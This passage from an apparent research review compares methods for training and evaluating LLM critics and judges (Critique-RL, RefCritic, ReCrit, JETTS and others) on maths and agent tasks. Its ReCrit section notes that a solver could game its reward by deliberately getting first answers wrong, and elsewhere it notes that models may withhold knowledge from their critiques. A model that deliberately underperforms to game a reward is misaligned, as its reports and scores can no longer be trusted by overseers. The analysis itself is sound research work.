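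DeepCritic did raise more false alarms on the hardest test set, Omni-MATH, where the share of right solutions it approved fell from 81% to 71%. There was no revision test on that set or with the critic after fine-tuning alone, so it is unclear whether DeepCritic, like CTRL, went through a phase when its verdicts had improved but its corrections had not.

Some of the gain may also come from critiques that give away the answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had a lower F1 than DeepCritic (63.4%) but led to higher accuracy on MATH500, at 80.0% with the smaller solver and 83.4% with the larger. Yang and colleagues list its results separately because it often continued past the first error, against instructions, and worked out the correct answer. DeepCritic sometimes did this too. In their full-length example, the problem is to find the remainder when 2⁸ is divided by 5.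 The solution gives 3, and DeepCritic's critique includes the correct remainder, 1. A solver could copy that answer without working out what went wrong.

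## Critique-RL: what a critic learns when only corrections are rewarded

CTRL's critic barely improved its verdicts when its reward depended only on corrections. In October 2025, Xi and colleagues examined this kind of reward more closely in mathematics critics and found that it made them either too cautious or too quick to object. Their method, Critique-RL, also rewards correct verdicts, and it led to better corrections as well as better verdicts.

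### Three ways to reward a correction

The first experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on GSM8K. Xi and colleagues fine-tuned one copy, the solver, to solve problems and to revise its solutions after reading a critique. The solver then stayed fixed. They fine-tuned another copy as the critic, using critiques that had led to correct answers, and then trained it further with one of three rewards. Each reward depended only on whether the solver's answer was correct before and after revision.

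| Reward | Wrong, then right | Wrong, then wrong | Right, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Change | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Repair-weighted | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The final-answer and change rewards made the critic cautious, and the solver spoiled fewer right answers but hardly improved at repairing wrong ones. The repair-weighted reward made the critic aggressive, and the solver repaired more wrong answers but also spoiled right ones more often. Each of the three rewards made the critic better at judging either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at judging the other kind.

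The effects were small. The axes of the published training curves run only from 77% to 80% for accuracy after revision, 8% to 12% for repairs, and 1.8% to 2.6% for damage.

### Where the two biases come from

Xi and colleagues suggest that the rewards fail because they are based on the usefulness of the feedback and not on the verdict. The reward formulas suggest a more specific explanation, but it is an inference that Xi and colleagues did not test.

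The change reward equals the final-answer reward, minus 1 if the first answer was right. The solver wrote that answer before the critic saw it, so the critique can't affect the subtraction. For any given answer, the two rewards rank critiques in the same order. If the training algorithm compares several critiques of the same answer, the subtraction cancels out. Otherwise it affects only the noise in training. So it makes sense that both rewards produced the same kind of critic.

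The repair-weighted reward counts one repair as much as keeping five right answers, so it encourages more flagging than net gain does. Flagging an answer increases expected net gain when the odds that the answer is wrong exceed b/g, where b is the solver's chance of spoiling a flagged right answer and g is its chance of fixing a flagged wrong one. The repair-weighted reward lowers this threshold to 0.2b/g. If b is 0.6 and g is 0.2, flagging increases expected net gain only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be wrong, but it increases the expected repair-weighted reward whenever that probability is above 37.5%.

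For example, suppose the critic sees 100 answers, each with a 50% chance of being wrong. If it flags them all, and the solver repairs 10 wrong answers but spoils 30 right ones, the net loss is 20 right answers. The repair-weighted reward still rises by 4, because it adds 10 for the repairs and subtracts only 6 for the spoiled answers.

A shift in this threshold also explains the verdicts. A critic that raises its threshold approves more answers of both kinds, so it judges more of the right answers correctly and fewer of the wrong ones. Lowering the threshold does the opposite. The critic can shift its threshold either way without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

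The final-answer reward has no such bias, because its average is the accuracy after revision. If most answers start out right and the solver rarely fixes the wrong ones, caution is the best policy. But this reward probably carries little information about the verdict. In a later test, Xi and colleagues revised only the wrong answers, and the fine-tuned critic raised the 3B solver's GSM8K accuracy from 66.0% to 70.4%, so the solver fixed about 13% of its wrong answers. At that rate, a critic that correctly flags an error gets no reward about seven times out of eight, the same as if it had missed the error. It also gets the full reward after a false alarm if the solver ignores it.

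### Rewarding verdicts first

Critique-RL trains the critic in two stages of 500 steps. In stage one, the reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, and the solver's revision plays no part. In stage two, the critic maximises

final-answer reward + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × drift,

where drift measures how far the critic's outputs have moved from those of the stage-one critic. Both added terms are there to preserve the verdicts while the critic learns to give better advice.

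The verdict term pulls the threshold for flagging towards 50%. With both rewards, and leaving drift aside, flagging has the higher expected reward when the probability of an error exceeds (b + β₁)/(g + b + 2β₁). In the example above, the threshold falls from 75% to 67% if β₁ is 0.2 and to 58% if it is 0.9. It's unclear which value Xi and colleagues used, since the main text gives 0.2 and the appendix 0.9. With either value, stage two rewards some flags that would be expected to lower accuracy. The method can still do better overall because the critic gets a verdict reward for every critique, whether or not the solver manages to use it.

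The Critique-RL paper compares its method with plain fine-tuning and three other ways of training a critic. STaR repeatedly fine-tunes the critic on its own critiques that led to right answers. The other two are CTRL and Retroformer, which also bases its reward on the revised answer. The table shows verdict accuracy and net gain in percentage points for the 3B model. AQuA is a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

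| Critic | MATH, gain | MATH, verdicts | GSM8K, gain | GSM8K, verdicts | AQuA, gain | AQuA, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 7.34 | 66.51% | 3.11 | 76.34% | −3.54 | 61.97% |
| STaR | 7.48 | 66.97% | 5.91 | 74.79% | 0.39 | 66.13% |
| Retroformer | 7.64 | 65.11% | 4.47 | 77.59% | 1.18 | 58.44% |
| CTRL | 9.24 | 69.29% | 4.55 | 76.71% | 3.54 | 62.20% |
| Critique-RL | 11.70 | 82.80% | 9.86 | 87.44% | 6.69 | 69.92% |

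Critique-RL had the highest verdict accuracy and the largest net gain from corrections on all three test sets, and did so again with a 7B model. But its lead in verdict accuracy was much larger than its lead in net gain. On MATH, it was ahead of CTRL by 13.5 points in verdict accuracy and 2.5 points in net gain.

The table doesn't include a retry without a critique, so some of every method's gain may come from the second attempt itself. In a related control with the 7B model, Xi and colleagues trained the solver directly with reinforcement learning and took a majority vote over 12 of its attempts, which scored 56.8% on MATH. Critique-RL scored 58.4% with one attempt, one critique and one revision, so extra attempts alone probably don't explain its result.

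### How often the two scores agree

On AQuA, Retroformer had the least accurate verdicts of the five methods but a larger net gain than two of the others. The numbers are small, though. Out of 254 questions, Retroformer gained a net 3 right answers, STaR gained 1 and the fine-tuned critic lost 9.

Comparing every pair of the five methods at two model sizes and on three test sets gives 60 comparisons. In 45 of them, the method with the more accurate verdicts also had the larger net gain. Critique-RL accounts for 24 of these 45 because it came first on both scores every time. Among the other four methods, the scores agreed in only 21 of 36 comparisons, little better than chance. As in CriticBench, verdict accuracy identified the clear leader but was a poor guide to how the other methods ranked.

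The same thing happened with a model from another family. When Xi and colleagues used Llama3.2-3B on GSM8K, the fine-tuned critic's verdicts were more accurate (68.1%) than those of Retroformer (63.9%) or CTRL (66.0%), but its net gain was only 1.5 points, about half of the other two critics' gains.

Progress within a single training run was also uneven. These are the results for the 3B model on MATH:

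| Point in training | Verdict accuracy | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Before stage one | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| After stage one | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| After stage two | 82.8% | 48.6% |

Stage one improved verdicts by 12 points but corrections by less than 2. Stage two improved verdicts by only 4 points and corrections by nearly 3. In one published example, for instance, the stage-one critic noticed that an answer was wrong but gave poor advice, and the revision was wrong too. After stage two, the critic's advice on the same answer led to a correct revision.

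Xi and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. The next table groups their results by whether the critic was first trained on verdicts and whether the correction stage included the verdict and drift terms. CTRL serves as the critic with neither, although it used a slightly different training algorithm.

| Verdict stage first? | Verdict and drift terms later? | MATH, right after revision | MATH, verdicts | AQuA, right after revision | AQuA, verdicts |
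|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% | 53.5% | 62.2% |
| No | Yes | 47.6% | 79.7% | 53.9% | 66.5% |
| Yes | No | 47.3% | 77.7% | 53.5% | 61.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 48.6% | 82.8% | 56.7% | 69.9% |

On MATH, each addition added between 1 and 1.5 points. The scores also conflict for the critic in the third row. Compared with the critic that stopped after stage one, its verdicts were slightly worse (77.7% against 78.7%), but its corrections were better (47.3% against 45.9%). On AQuA, the same change made both scores worse.

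In another test, Xi and colleagues replaced the final-answer reward in stage two with the change reward, and accuracy after revision fell by 0.4 points on MATH and 2.8 on AQuA. They think the final-answer reward did better because it directly optimises the measured accuracy, but the change reward does that too. Since the critic can't affect the difference between the two rewards, the gap is probably noise from training. The 2.8-point gap on AQuA is as large as the effect of leaving out stage one, so the AQuA results are weak evidence of which parts of the method matter.

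### Harder questions and stronger solvers

Verdict accuracy is a particularly poor guide when the solver usually gets the questions wrong. The paper reports results for two stronger solvers on TheoremQA, a set of university-level questions in mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B got 21.6% right at first, and Qwen2.5-72B got 21.4%.

| Critic | Reasoning solver, gain | Reasoning solver, verdicts | 72B solver, gain | 72B solver, verdicts |
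|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8.13 | 24.4% | 0.25 | 23.0% |
| Retroformer | 7.75 | 22.4% | 0.38 | 21.4% |
| CTRL | 7.38 | 21.3% | 0.13 | 21.1% |
| Critique-RL | 8.75 | 51.1% | 2.13 | 46.6% |

A critic would have a verdict accuracy of about 21% or 22% here if it approved every answer, and about 78% if it rejected every answer. The three baseline critics were therefore close to approving everything. Critique-RL more than doubled their accuracy but still scored far below the 78% it would have reached by rejecting everything.

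The reasoning solver gained 7 to 8 points with critics that had approved most of its wrong answers. It writes a second answer regardless of the verdict, so most of these corrections probably came from trying again. The 72B solver gained almost nothing with critics whose verdicts were about equally poor. Net gain depended much more on the solver than on which of the three critics it was paired with. For the reasoning solver, 27 extra points of verdict accuracy added only 0.6 points to the gain.

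Xi and colleagues later added an even more extreme case from the 2025 AIME competition. Only 6.67% of the initial answers were correct, and the fine-tuned critic's verdict accuracy was also 6.67%, the score it would get by approving every answer. Answer accuracy still rose by 0.83 points after revision.

### Corrections with perfect verdicts

Like CriticBench, the study includes a test with perfect verdicts, where the solver revises only the wrong answers, so differences between critics should come from their advice. For the 3B model on MATH, accuracy after revision was 48.4% with the fine-tuned critic, 50.2% with CTRL and 53.3% with Critique-RL. Since 63.1% of the answers were wrong at first, revision corrected 18%, 21% and 26% of the wrong answers, respectively.

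With perfect verdicts for both critics, Critique-RL's lead over CTRL grew in all six combinations of model and test set. On MATH with the 3B model it rose from 2.5 to 3.1 points, and on AQuA with the 7B model from 0.8 to 4.7. The lead should have shrunk if it had come mainly from Critique-RL's verdicts. Xi and colleagues conclude that learning to judge answers also helped the critic give better advice. This is plausible, since a critic that has found the actual error can tell the solver something specific.

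Another reading is possible, because Xi and colleagues don't say whether the critic was told that all the answers here were wrong. If it wasn't, it would sometimes have praised a wrong answer, giving the solver no reason to change it. Critique-RL's better verdicts would then have helped it even in this test.

GPT-4o also examined 600 Critique-RL critiques that had led to repairs. It found that 96.2% had the right verdict and rated 93.3% as high quality. Because the sample included only successes, these figures don't show how often a good verdict failed to produce a repair. They also don't separate critiques that explain the error from those that give away the answer, and a correction reward favours both equally.

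### RefCritic: one reward for the verdict and the repair

A few months before Critique-RL, *RefCritic* (July 2025) combined the rewards for verdicts and corrections differently. The critic gets 1 point for a correct verdict. If it rejects a wrong answer, the solver writes eight revisions, and the critic also gets λ times the share of them that are right. *RefCritic* first set λ to 0, because generating revisions takes a lot of compute, and later raised it to 1.

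Damage has no direct effect on this reward. The critic loses its point for the verdict when it raises a false alarm, whether the solver ignores the alarm or spoils the answer. By the same reasoning as before, a flag is worthwhile when the probability of an error exceeds 1/(2 + λg), which doesn't involve b. With λ at 1 and g at 0.2, the threshold is 45%, even if the solver spoils most of the right answers that the critic flags. This matters less on very hard problems, where few initial answers are right. *ProCrit* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in posts with images and text, similarly rewards its critic for scoring drafts accurately and for feedback that leads to a verifiable correction. It treats feedback that brings no visible improvement as neutral.

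RefCritic begins with an experiment in which better verdicts barely improved corrections. Fine-tuning raised the verdict accuracy of a Qwen2.5-14B critic on AIME 2025 from 51.8% to 80.6%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The paper reports that the critic often reached the right verdict by superficial reasoning and gave vague advice. Even its 80.6% verdict accuracy was lower than the roughly 86% it would have scored by rejecting every answer, since the solver was right only 14.4% of the time.

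With a stronger reasoning model as both solver and critic, about half the first answers were right, so the verdict score is more informative. Fine-tuning raised the verdict score from 71.5% to 78.9%, while accuracy after revision fell from 52.1% to 51.4%. That drop isn't reliable, because the main results for the same comparison show a rise from 50.0% to 51.3%.

The later experiments include a control that Critique-RL lacks. After 600 steps with the verdict reward alone, one copy of the Qwen critic continued training with the same reward and another continued with both. The table shows accuracy after revision.

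| Training of the Qwen critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward | 18.5% | 19.1% | 51.4% |
| Then more verdict reward | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Or then both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

Training with the refinement reward raised scores 1.3 to 2.1 points above what the same amount of extra verdict training achieved. But the verdict reward alone produced roughly three quarters or more of the improvement over fine-tuning. The OlympiadBench result is the most reliable because each AIME set has only 30 problems.

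This seems to contradict the fine-tuning experiment, where much better verdicts brought almost no gain. The results probably differ because the critic reached its verdicts differently. During reinforcement learning, its average output grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500, which suggests that it was checking the solutions in more detail. Fine-tuning raised the verdict score without making the critiques noticeably longer. Critics with the same verdict score could therefore give very different advice, depending on how they were trained.

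The refinement reward helped the reasoning model less. Adding it raised accuracy by 1.2 points on AIME 2025 but lowered it by 0.7 points on AIME 2024 and 0.1 points on OlympiadBench. There was no matched run to control for the extra training.

### ReCrit: training the solver to respond to criticism

The rewards so far all train the critic. *ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the solver, which answers a multiple-choice science question, gets a standard message about its answer, and then answers again. The message supports the first answer, opposes it, or neutrally asks the solver to check its reasoning. It contains no information about the correct answer, and its tone is chosen at random, so the solver can't learn a simple rule such as changing its answer whenever someone objects.

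The reward is 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.6 for keeping a right one, −0.1 for leaving a wrong answer wrong and −1 for replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Correcting a wrong answer is therefore worth 1.1 more than leaving it wrong, while keeping a right one is worth 1.6 more than losing it. As a result, the odds that the first answer is wrong must be about 1.45 times as high as under the final-answer reward before a change is worthwhile. The repair-weighted reward in Critique-RL's first experiment had the opposite bias, toward changing answers.

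Training the solver with this reward creates a risk that doesn't arise with a critic. A solver that corrects a wrong first answer gets a higher reward than one that is right both times, so it could increase its reward by getting the first answer wrong on purpose. Xu and colleagues put most of the training weight on the second answer, which should limit this. First-answer accuracy fell by only 0.4 to 3 points for the 4B model and stayed the same or rose for the 9B model.

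Across tests in chemistry, biomedicine and earth science, average accuracy after feedback rose from 38.2% to 51.5% for the 4B model and from 45.4% to 55.6% for the 9B model. The table shows how the 9B result changed as Xu and colleagues added each part of the system, with repairs and damage given as shares of all questions.

| Version of the 9B system | Repaired | Spoiled | Net gain | Right after feedback |
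|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.78% | 2.68% | +0.11 | 45.40% |
| Final-answer reward | 3.89% | 3.72% | +0.17 | 45.03% |
| Separate rewards for the four outcomes | 7.54% | 3.33% | +4.21 | 50.12% |
| Adjusted weights | 7.27% | 2.17% | +5.10 | 51.24% |
| More weight on the second answer | 8.11% | 1.68% | +6.43 | 53.00% |
| Extra model picks the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% | +8.97 | 55.59% |

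With the final-answer reward, repairs to wrong answers and damage to right ones both rose and nearly cancelled out. Xu and colleagues argue that this reward can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones, and that separate rewards for the four outcomes solve the problem. The definitions only partly support this. For a given first answer, the final-answer reward is already higher when a wrong answer is repaired or a right one is kept. The separate rewards change how much each outcome counts, but not which outcome is better, so the jump from 0.17 to 4.21 points remains hard to explain.

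The last row also needs care because it adds another model of the same size, which reads the question and the candidate answers, reasons briefly and chooses the final option. This amounts to another attempt at the question, which none of the earlier rows had. It raised accuracy by 2.6 points but nearly tripled the damage. Before that step, training had roughly tripled the repairs and reduced the damage by more than a third, which is better evidence that the solver had learned when to change its answer.

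The complete system could still lower the accuracy of a solver that starts out mostly right. On the biomedical test, the 4B version corrected 31 of 130 wrong answers (24%) and spoiled 12 of 42 right ones (29%). Accuracy still rose 11 points because three quarters of the answers were wrong at first. If those rates stayed the same, a solver that began with more than about 45% of its answers right would lose accuracy.

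## JETTS: judges that rank answers well but write unhelpful critiques

The critics in the last two sections judged one answer at a time. A critic can also compare several answers to the same question and pick the best, which may raise accuracy without revising any of them. In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the same critics at picking answers and at writing critiques. In their published scores, the critic that was worst at picking answers wrote the most useful critiques. Much of this result comes from how they defined the scores.

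### Two jobs for the same judge

The JETTS benchmark (Judge Evaluation for Test-Time Scaling) tests ten "judges", which are models of 7 to 70 billion parameters trained to evaluate other models' answers. Eight solvers of similar sizes supply the answers, and the eight test sets cover mathematics, programming and following instructions.

In the ranking task, the solver writes ten answers to each question. It writes one, the greedy answer, by always choosing the most likely next word or word piece, and the other nine with some randomness. Most judges compare every pair of answers twice, swapping the order the second time, and the answer with the most wins is the judge's choice. Themis 8B can't compare pairs, so it rates each answer from 1 to 5.

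In the refinement task, the judge rates the solver's greedy answer and writes a critique. The solver reads both, then either revises the answer or replies that it needs no revision. This can happen up to nine times. The judge then picks the final answer from the original and all the revisions. Only six judges could do this task. Zhou and colleagues tested each of them on 32 pairings of solver and test set, using four solvers and all eight test sets. In a third task, the judge chooses which unfinished solutions the solver should continue.

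The ranking score is called normalised helpfulness:

h = (accuracy of the judge's picks − accuracy of the greedy answers) / (accuracy of perfect picks − accuracy of the greedy answers)

Helpfulness is 1 for a judge that always picks a right answer when there is one, and 0 for a judge that does no better than the greedy answer. For example, Llama-3.1-8B's greedy answers were right on 24.7% of the hardest MATH problems, and at least one of its ten answers was right on 53.5%. SFR-Judge 70B picked a right answer on 36.7%, so its helpfulness was (36.7 − 24.7)/(53.5 − 24.7), or 0.42.

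The refinement score, called the effective improvement ratio, is the smaller of two ratios:

- accuracy after refinement / accuracy of the greedy answers
- accuracy after refinement / accuracy of the same judge's picks from ten fresh answers

A score above 1 means refinement beat both alternatives. Zhou and colleagues calculated the score for each pairing and then averaged each judge's scores. No judge's average exceeded 1, and the researchers concluded that the critiques were ineffective.

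### How much of the reversal is real

The second ratio compares the revisions with the judge's own picks, so a high score is harder for a better ranker to get. If two judges' critiques lead to equally accurate revisions, the better ranker gets the lower refinement score.

This effect can be large. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, the judge with the more useful critiques gets a much lower score. After refinement, the solver got 29.8% right with SFR-Judge 70B's critiques and 26.4% with Themis's. But SFR-Judge 70B had picked right answers on 36.7% of the problems and Themis on only 21.2%. SFR-Judge 70B therefore scores 0.81 (29.8/36.7), while Themis scores 1.07 (26.4/24.7).

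A critic can lose points even when its critiques change nothing. When SFR-Judge 8B critiqued Qwen-2.5-32B's MATH solutions, accuracy was 57.1% before and after refinement, and no revision repaired a wrong answer. The judge scored only 0.967 because its picks from fresh answers had reached 59.1% accuracy.

The table separates the two ratios. Its last two columns are averages over the 32 pairings, calculated from the published ratios.

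| Judge | Ranking score | Refinement score | Refined / greedy | Refined / own picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge 70B | 0.171 | 0.951 | 1.029 | 0.958 |
| SFR-Judge 8B | 0.035 | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.955 |
| SFR-Judge 12B | 0.013 | 0.943 | 0.995 | 0.956 |
| Prometheus-2 8x7B | −0.079 | 0.966 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Prometheus-2 7B | −0.107 | 0.976 | 1.002 | 1.019 |
| Themis 8B | −0.149 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.025 |

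When the baseline is the greedy answers, the best ranker, SFR-Judge 70B, also wrote the most useful critiques. Its critiques raised accuracy by an average of 1.2 percentage points, while those from Themis left it almost unchanged, so the two judges' order is no longer reversed.

Among the other five judges, the worse rankers still tend to do slightly better at refinement, but mostly because of MBPP+, the set of basic Python problems. Without it, their ratios to the greedy answers range only from 0.995 to 1.006 and no longer rise or fall with the ranking scores.

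SFR-Judge 8B made Qwen-2.5-72B's results on MBPP+ worse. Qwen first solved 288 of the 378 problems, but only 266 of its final programs were correct. At most 9 of the initially wrong programs ever had a correct revision, so between 22 and 31 correct programs must have been replaced by wrong ones. This loss reflects the judge's final choices as well as its critiques, because the judge could have kept the original programs.

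Themis's refinement score of 0.996, the highest of the six, mostly reflects how little it changed the answers. Even always choosing the best of the original answers and Themis's revisions would have raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. A judge that approved every answer and picked at random would score about 0.99, so the score can't distinguish Themis from a judge that does nothing.

Taking the smaller ratio in each pairing also lowers every judge's average. If chance raises one ratio and lowers the other, only the lower one counts. Prometheus-2 7B, for example, averages slightly above 1 on both ratios, but its refinement score is 0.976. The lack of scores above 1 is therefore weaker evidence against the critiques than it seems.

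There is still little sign that most of the judges helped. Only SFR-Judge 70B clearly raised accuracy above that of the greedy answers, and about 85% of its total gain came from the weakest solver, Llama-3.1-8B. That solver gained 3.9 points on average, while the other three gained about 0.2.

Some of that gain may come from the judge's own ability to solve the problems, as in Zhang and Shrestha's experiments with reviewers. SFR-Judge 70B is fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-70B, which solved 43.8% of the MATH problems by itself. The 8B solver reached only 29.8% with the judge's critiques and 36.7% with the judge's picks.

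### What the critiques said

Zhou and colleagues read more than 100 critiques alongside the answers being critiqued and found two common faults. Some critiques praised wrong answers for being clear and well organised. Others complained about minor points of style in correct answers, which led to pointless revisions that could introduce errors.

In one example, the problem asks how many squares in a 5 × 5 grid contain the centre square. The correct answer is 19, but Qwen-2.5-72B answered 14 because it counted only four of the nine 3 × 3 squares that contain it. SFR-Judge 70B's critique praised the format and described the explanation as easy to follow and the count as accurate. Refinement stopped there because the critique identified no error to correct.

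In another, Llama-3.1-8B correctly found a cosine of −24/25. SFR-Judge 70B said that the answer was accurate but had more steps than necessary, and the solver went on revising for six rounds. The critique would get full marks for verdict accuracy because the judge recognized that the answer was correct, but a solver told to improve its answer whenever the critique finds anything to improve may still revise it.

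These examples suggest that judges may rank better than they critique partly because ranking lets them compare answers. A judge can pick the best of ten answers without knowing what is wrong with the others, but to write a critique it has to find the fault in one answer with no alternative beside it. In JETTS, the judges wrote their critiques while rating a single answer, and their ratings were often too lenient. When SFR-Judge 70B chose among Llama-3.1-8B's answers on MATH, 36.7% of its picks were right with pairwise comparisons, but only 29.4% were right when it rated each answer separately.

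The difference in format also makes Themis look worse as a ranker, because it was the only one of the six judges whose ranking score had to come from separate ratings.

### Revisions against fresh answers

The second ratio is a poor way to compare judges, but it is useful for deciding how to use one judge. A developer who can generate ten answers per question can request ten fresh ones and let the judge choose, or request one answer and up to nine revisions. The same judge makes the final choice either way, so the comparison isolates the value of revising rather than starting again. Ten fresh answers are a harder baseline to beat than a plain retry because they allow nine extra attempts instead of one, and a choice among them.

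With SFR-Judge 70B as the judge, picking from fresh answers raised accuracy by an average of 3.3 points over the greedy answers, while refinement raised it by 1.2. Without AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo graded the answers, the gain from picking was 2.0 points and the gain from refinement was still 1.2.

Fresh answers gave the judge much more to choose from than revisions did. If the judge had always picked the best answer, the ten fresh answers would have raised accuracy by 16.6 points on average, compared with 2.9 points for the original answers and the revisions based on SFR-Judge 70B's critiques. Revisions tend to stay close to the original, and in JETTS there were often very few of them. Even with Llama-3.1-8B, which revised more than the other solvers, the final choice was most often the original answer.

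This also means that Zhou and colleagues allowed both options the same maximum number of answers but did not match the computation they used. Refinement could stop after one answer and one critique, while the alternative always used ten answers, and comparing them pairwise took 90 calls to the judge for each question. Refinement was less accurate but may have used much less computation, so we can't tell from these results which option gives more accuracy for the computation it uses.

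### Models that could tell but not explain

The gap between judging and explaining had appeared in earlier work at OpenAI. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned models to answer questions, judge whether an answer had a flaw, describe the flaw, and revise the answer. The main task was to summarise one aspect of a text. In one example, a model described the setting of a story about a king named Steve as a medieval kingdom. The critique said the answer should mention that the setting was a video game, and the revision placed the kingdom in Minecraft.

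Human reviewers found about 50% more flaws when they had a model's critiques to help them. The critiques also helped the larger models revise their own summaries, but the small models didn't improve.

Saunders and colleagues also had models revise their answers directly, without a critique. Revisions based on critiques were better than direct revisions when the model generated several critiques and kept a good one. This takes extra computation, so the fair comparison is with direct revision using the same amount of computation. Otherwise, some of the gain could come from the extra attempts and the selection.

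They also compared how well the models detected flawed answers with how well the same models stated the flaws. One model learned both skills together, so a gap between them couldn't come from comparing a strong judge with a weak critic. They found no clear trend of critiques catching up with detection as models improved, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in critiques.

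JETTS fits this explanation but is weaker evidence for it. A judge that picks the right answer from ten may have detected what is wrong with the other nine and left it out of its critique, or it may have detected nothing wrong with them and just scored one answer as more convincing.

### Refining many answers and voting

Fresh answers and revisions can also be combined. Bilal and colleagues, whose model writes, critiques and corrects its own solutions, generated eight solutions to each mathematics problem, revised each over four rounds, and took the most common answer among the eight. They argue that fresh answers soon become repetitive. When they grouped solutions to problems from the 2024 AIME competition by the similarity of their text, they found about 1.2 groups among two solutions and only 2.5 among 32.

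Their method beat a vote over eight unrevised solutions in most of their tests. The largest improvement was for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, from 29.4% to 58.0%. But most of this gain didn't depend on the critiques, as a version of the method without them shows:

| Model and test set | Vote, no revision | Revision without critique | Revision with critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | 29.4% | 55.6% | 58.0% |
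| Qwen2.5-1.5B, OlympiadBench | 12.5% | 23.0% | 24.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 79.0% | 80.4% | 81.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 39.5% | 44.9% | 47.2% |

On MATH500, revision without a critique produced 26.2 of the smaller model's 28.6-point gain. Critiques added 1.2 to 2.4 points in these four comparisons. The benefit is fairly consistent, but some of it could come from the extra computation used to write the critiques.

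The vote also used much less computation. In each round, the model continues or rewrites its solution, critiques it and corrects it, so each of the eight solutions takes 13 calls to the model instead of one. Bilal and colleagues report only the differences in computation between methods. If sampling eight solutions takes about eight times as much computation as generating one greedy solution, those differences imply that their method used between 6 and 34 times as much computation as the vote, depending on the model. They acknowledge that they did not test a vote with the same total computation, so the results don't establish that revising is a better use of computation than sampling more answers.

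They also counted how many individual solutions the correction step fixed and how many it made wrong, comparing each solution just before and just after the step. For some models and rounds, it made more solutions wrong than it fixed. The vote can still be right when this happens, because most of the other solutions may still have the right answer. The rewriting step, which these counts leave out, may also have contributed to the overall gains.

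In the worked example, a geometry problem with the answer 28°, one of eight solutions was right in the second and third rounds but changed to 112° in the fourth, and the critique didn't catch the error. The vote was still right because five of the eight solutions ended with 28°.

Bilal and colleagues present another of the eight as a successful correction, although its answer was 28° before and after. The critique rightly objected to the reasoning but proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make x equal to −34. The corrector ignored the equation and rebuilt the argument. The new argument is also wrong because it treats the angles at B and C as equal, when the equal sides AB and BC make the angles at A and C equal. A closed-loop score records only that a right answer stayed right, so it misses the errors in the critique's equation and the corrector's argument.

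### Newer judges

Judges have become considerably better at ranking since JETTS appeared. *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025) tested two newer judges, FARE-8B and FARE-20B, on the benchmark. FARE-20B was the only judge tested that improved on the greedy answers for every solver and test set. The smaller FARE-8B still struggled to help larger solvers on harder problems, as the small judges in JETTS had.

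Llama-3.1-8B reached 49.9% on MATH with FARE-20B as judge, compared with 29.9% with gpt-oss-20b. This result is probably from the ranking task. If it is, and the ten answers were the ones in the original benchmark, FARE-20B achieved 87% of the possible improvement, about twice the 42% that SFR-Judge 70B achieved. The result would then be strong evidence of progress in picking answers but little evidence about critiques.

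*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) reports more encouraging results for revision. In its experiments on open-ended tasks, judges picked finished answers, guided revisions and chose which partial answers to continue. Revision guided by a judge improved the answers in every setting. Choosing among partial answers was less reliable, and sometimes led to a worse answer than generating one directly.

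In the test with partial answers, the judge saw the marking criteria and the solver didn't. If the judge also saw them when guiding revisions, some of the improvement may come from knowing the criteria, as in the *Seq@K* experiment. The tasks also differ from most of those in JETTS, where an answer was either right or wrong. A critique can raise an open-ended answer's score by prompting the solver to add one missing point, even if the answer still isn't fully correct.

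## An accurate failure predictor that made agents fail more often

The judges in JETTS read finished answers. A critic can also step in while a model is still working. This is most useful with agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps by calling tools and reading the results. In a study from February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic to predict which runs would fail and used it to interrupt them. It predicted failure accurately on held-out tasks, but on two of three benchmarks its interruptions never raised an agent's success rate, and they lowered one agent's rate by at least 26 points.

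### Predicting failure and interrupting the run

The critic, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters, reads the task and the steps so far and estimates the probability that the run will fail. Its AUROC was 0.94, where 1 is a perfect ranking. A critic with 14 billion parameters did no better.

When the estimate exceeds 0.6, the system intervenes in one of two ways. A rollback undoes the agent's last action and lets it choose again. A warning leaves the action in place and adds a message that the critic predicts failure and the agent should reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested each intervention with the critic's raw probabilities and with rescaled ones, four variants in all.

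HotPotQA has questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, GAIA has harder questions that require tools, and ALFWorld has household tasks in a text-based world. The table shows success rates without the critic and the best and worst changes among the variants, in percentage points. For ALFWorld, the detailed results cover only two agents, and the results for GLM include only rollbacks.

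| Benchmark | Agent | Without the critic | Best change | Worst change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | −2.3 | −7.3 |
| HotPotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 0.0 | −3.7 |
| HotPotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | −26.0 | −29.3 |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | −4.4 | −10.0 |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | −3.3 | −11.1 |
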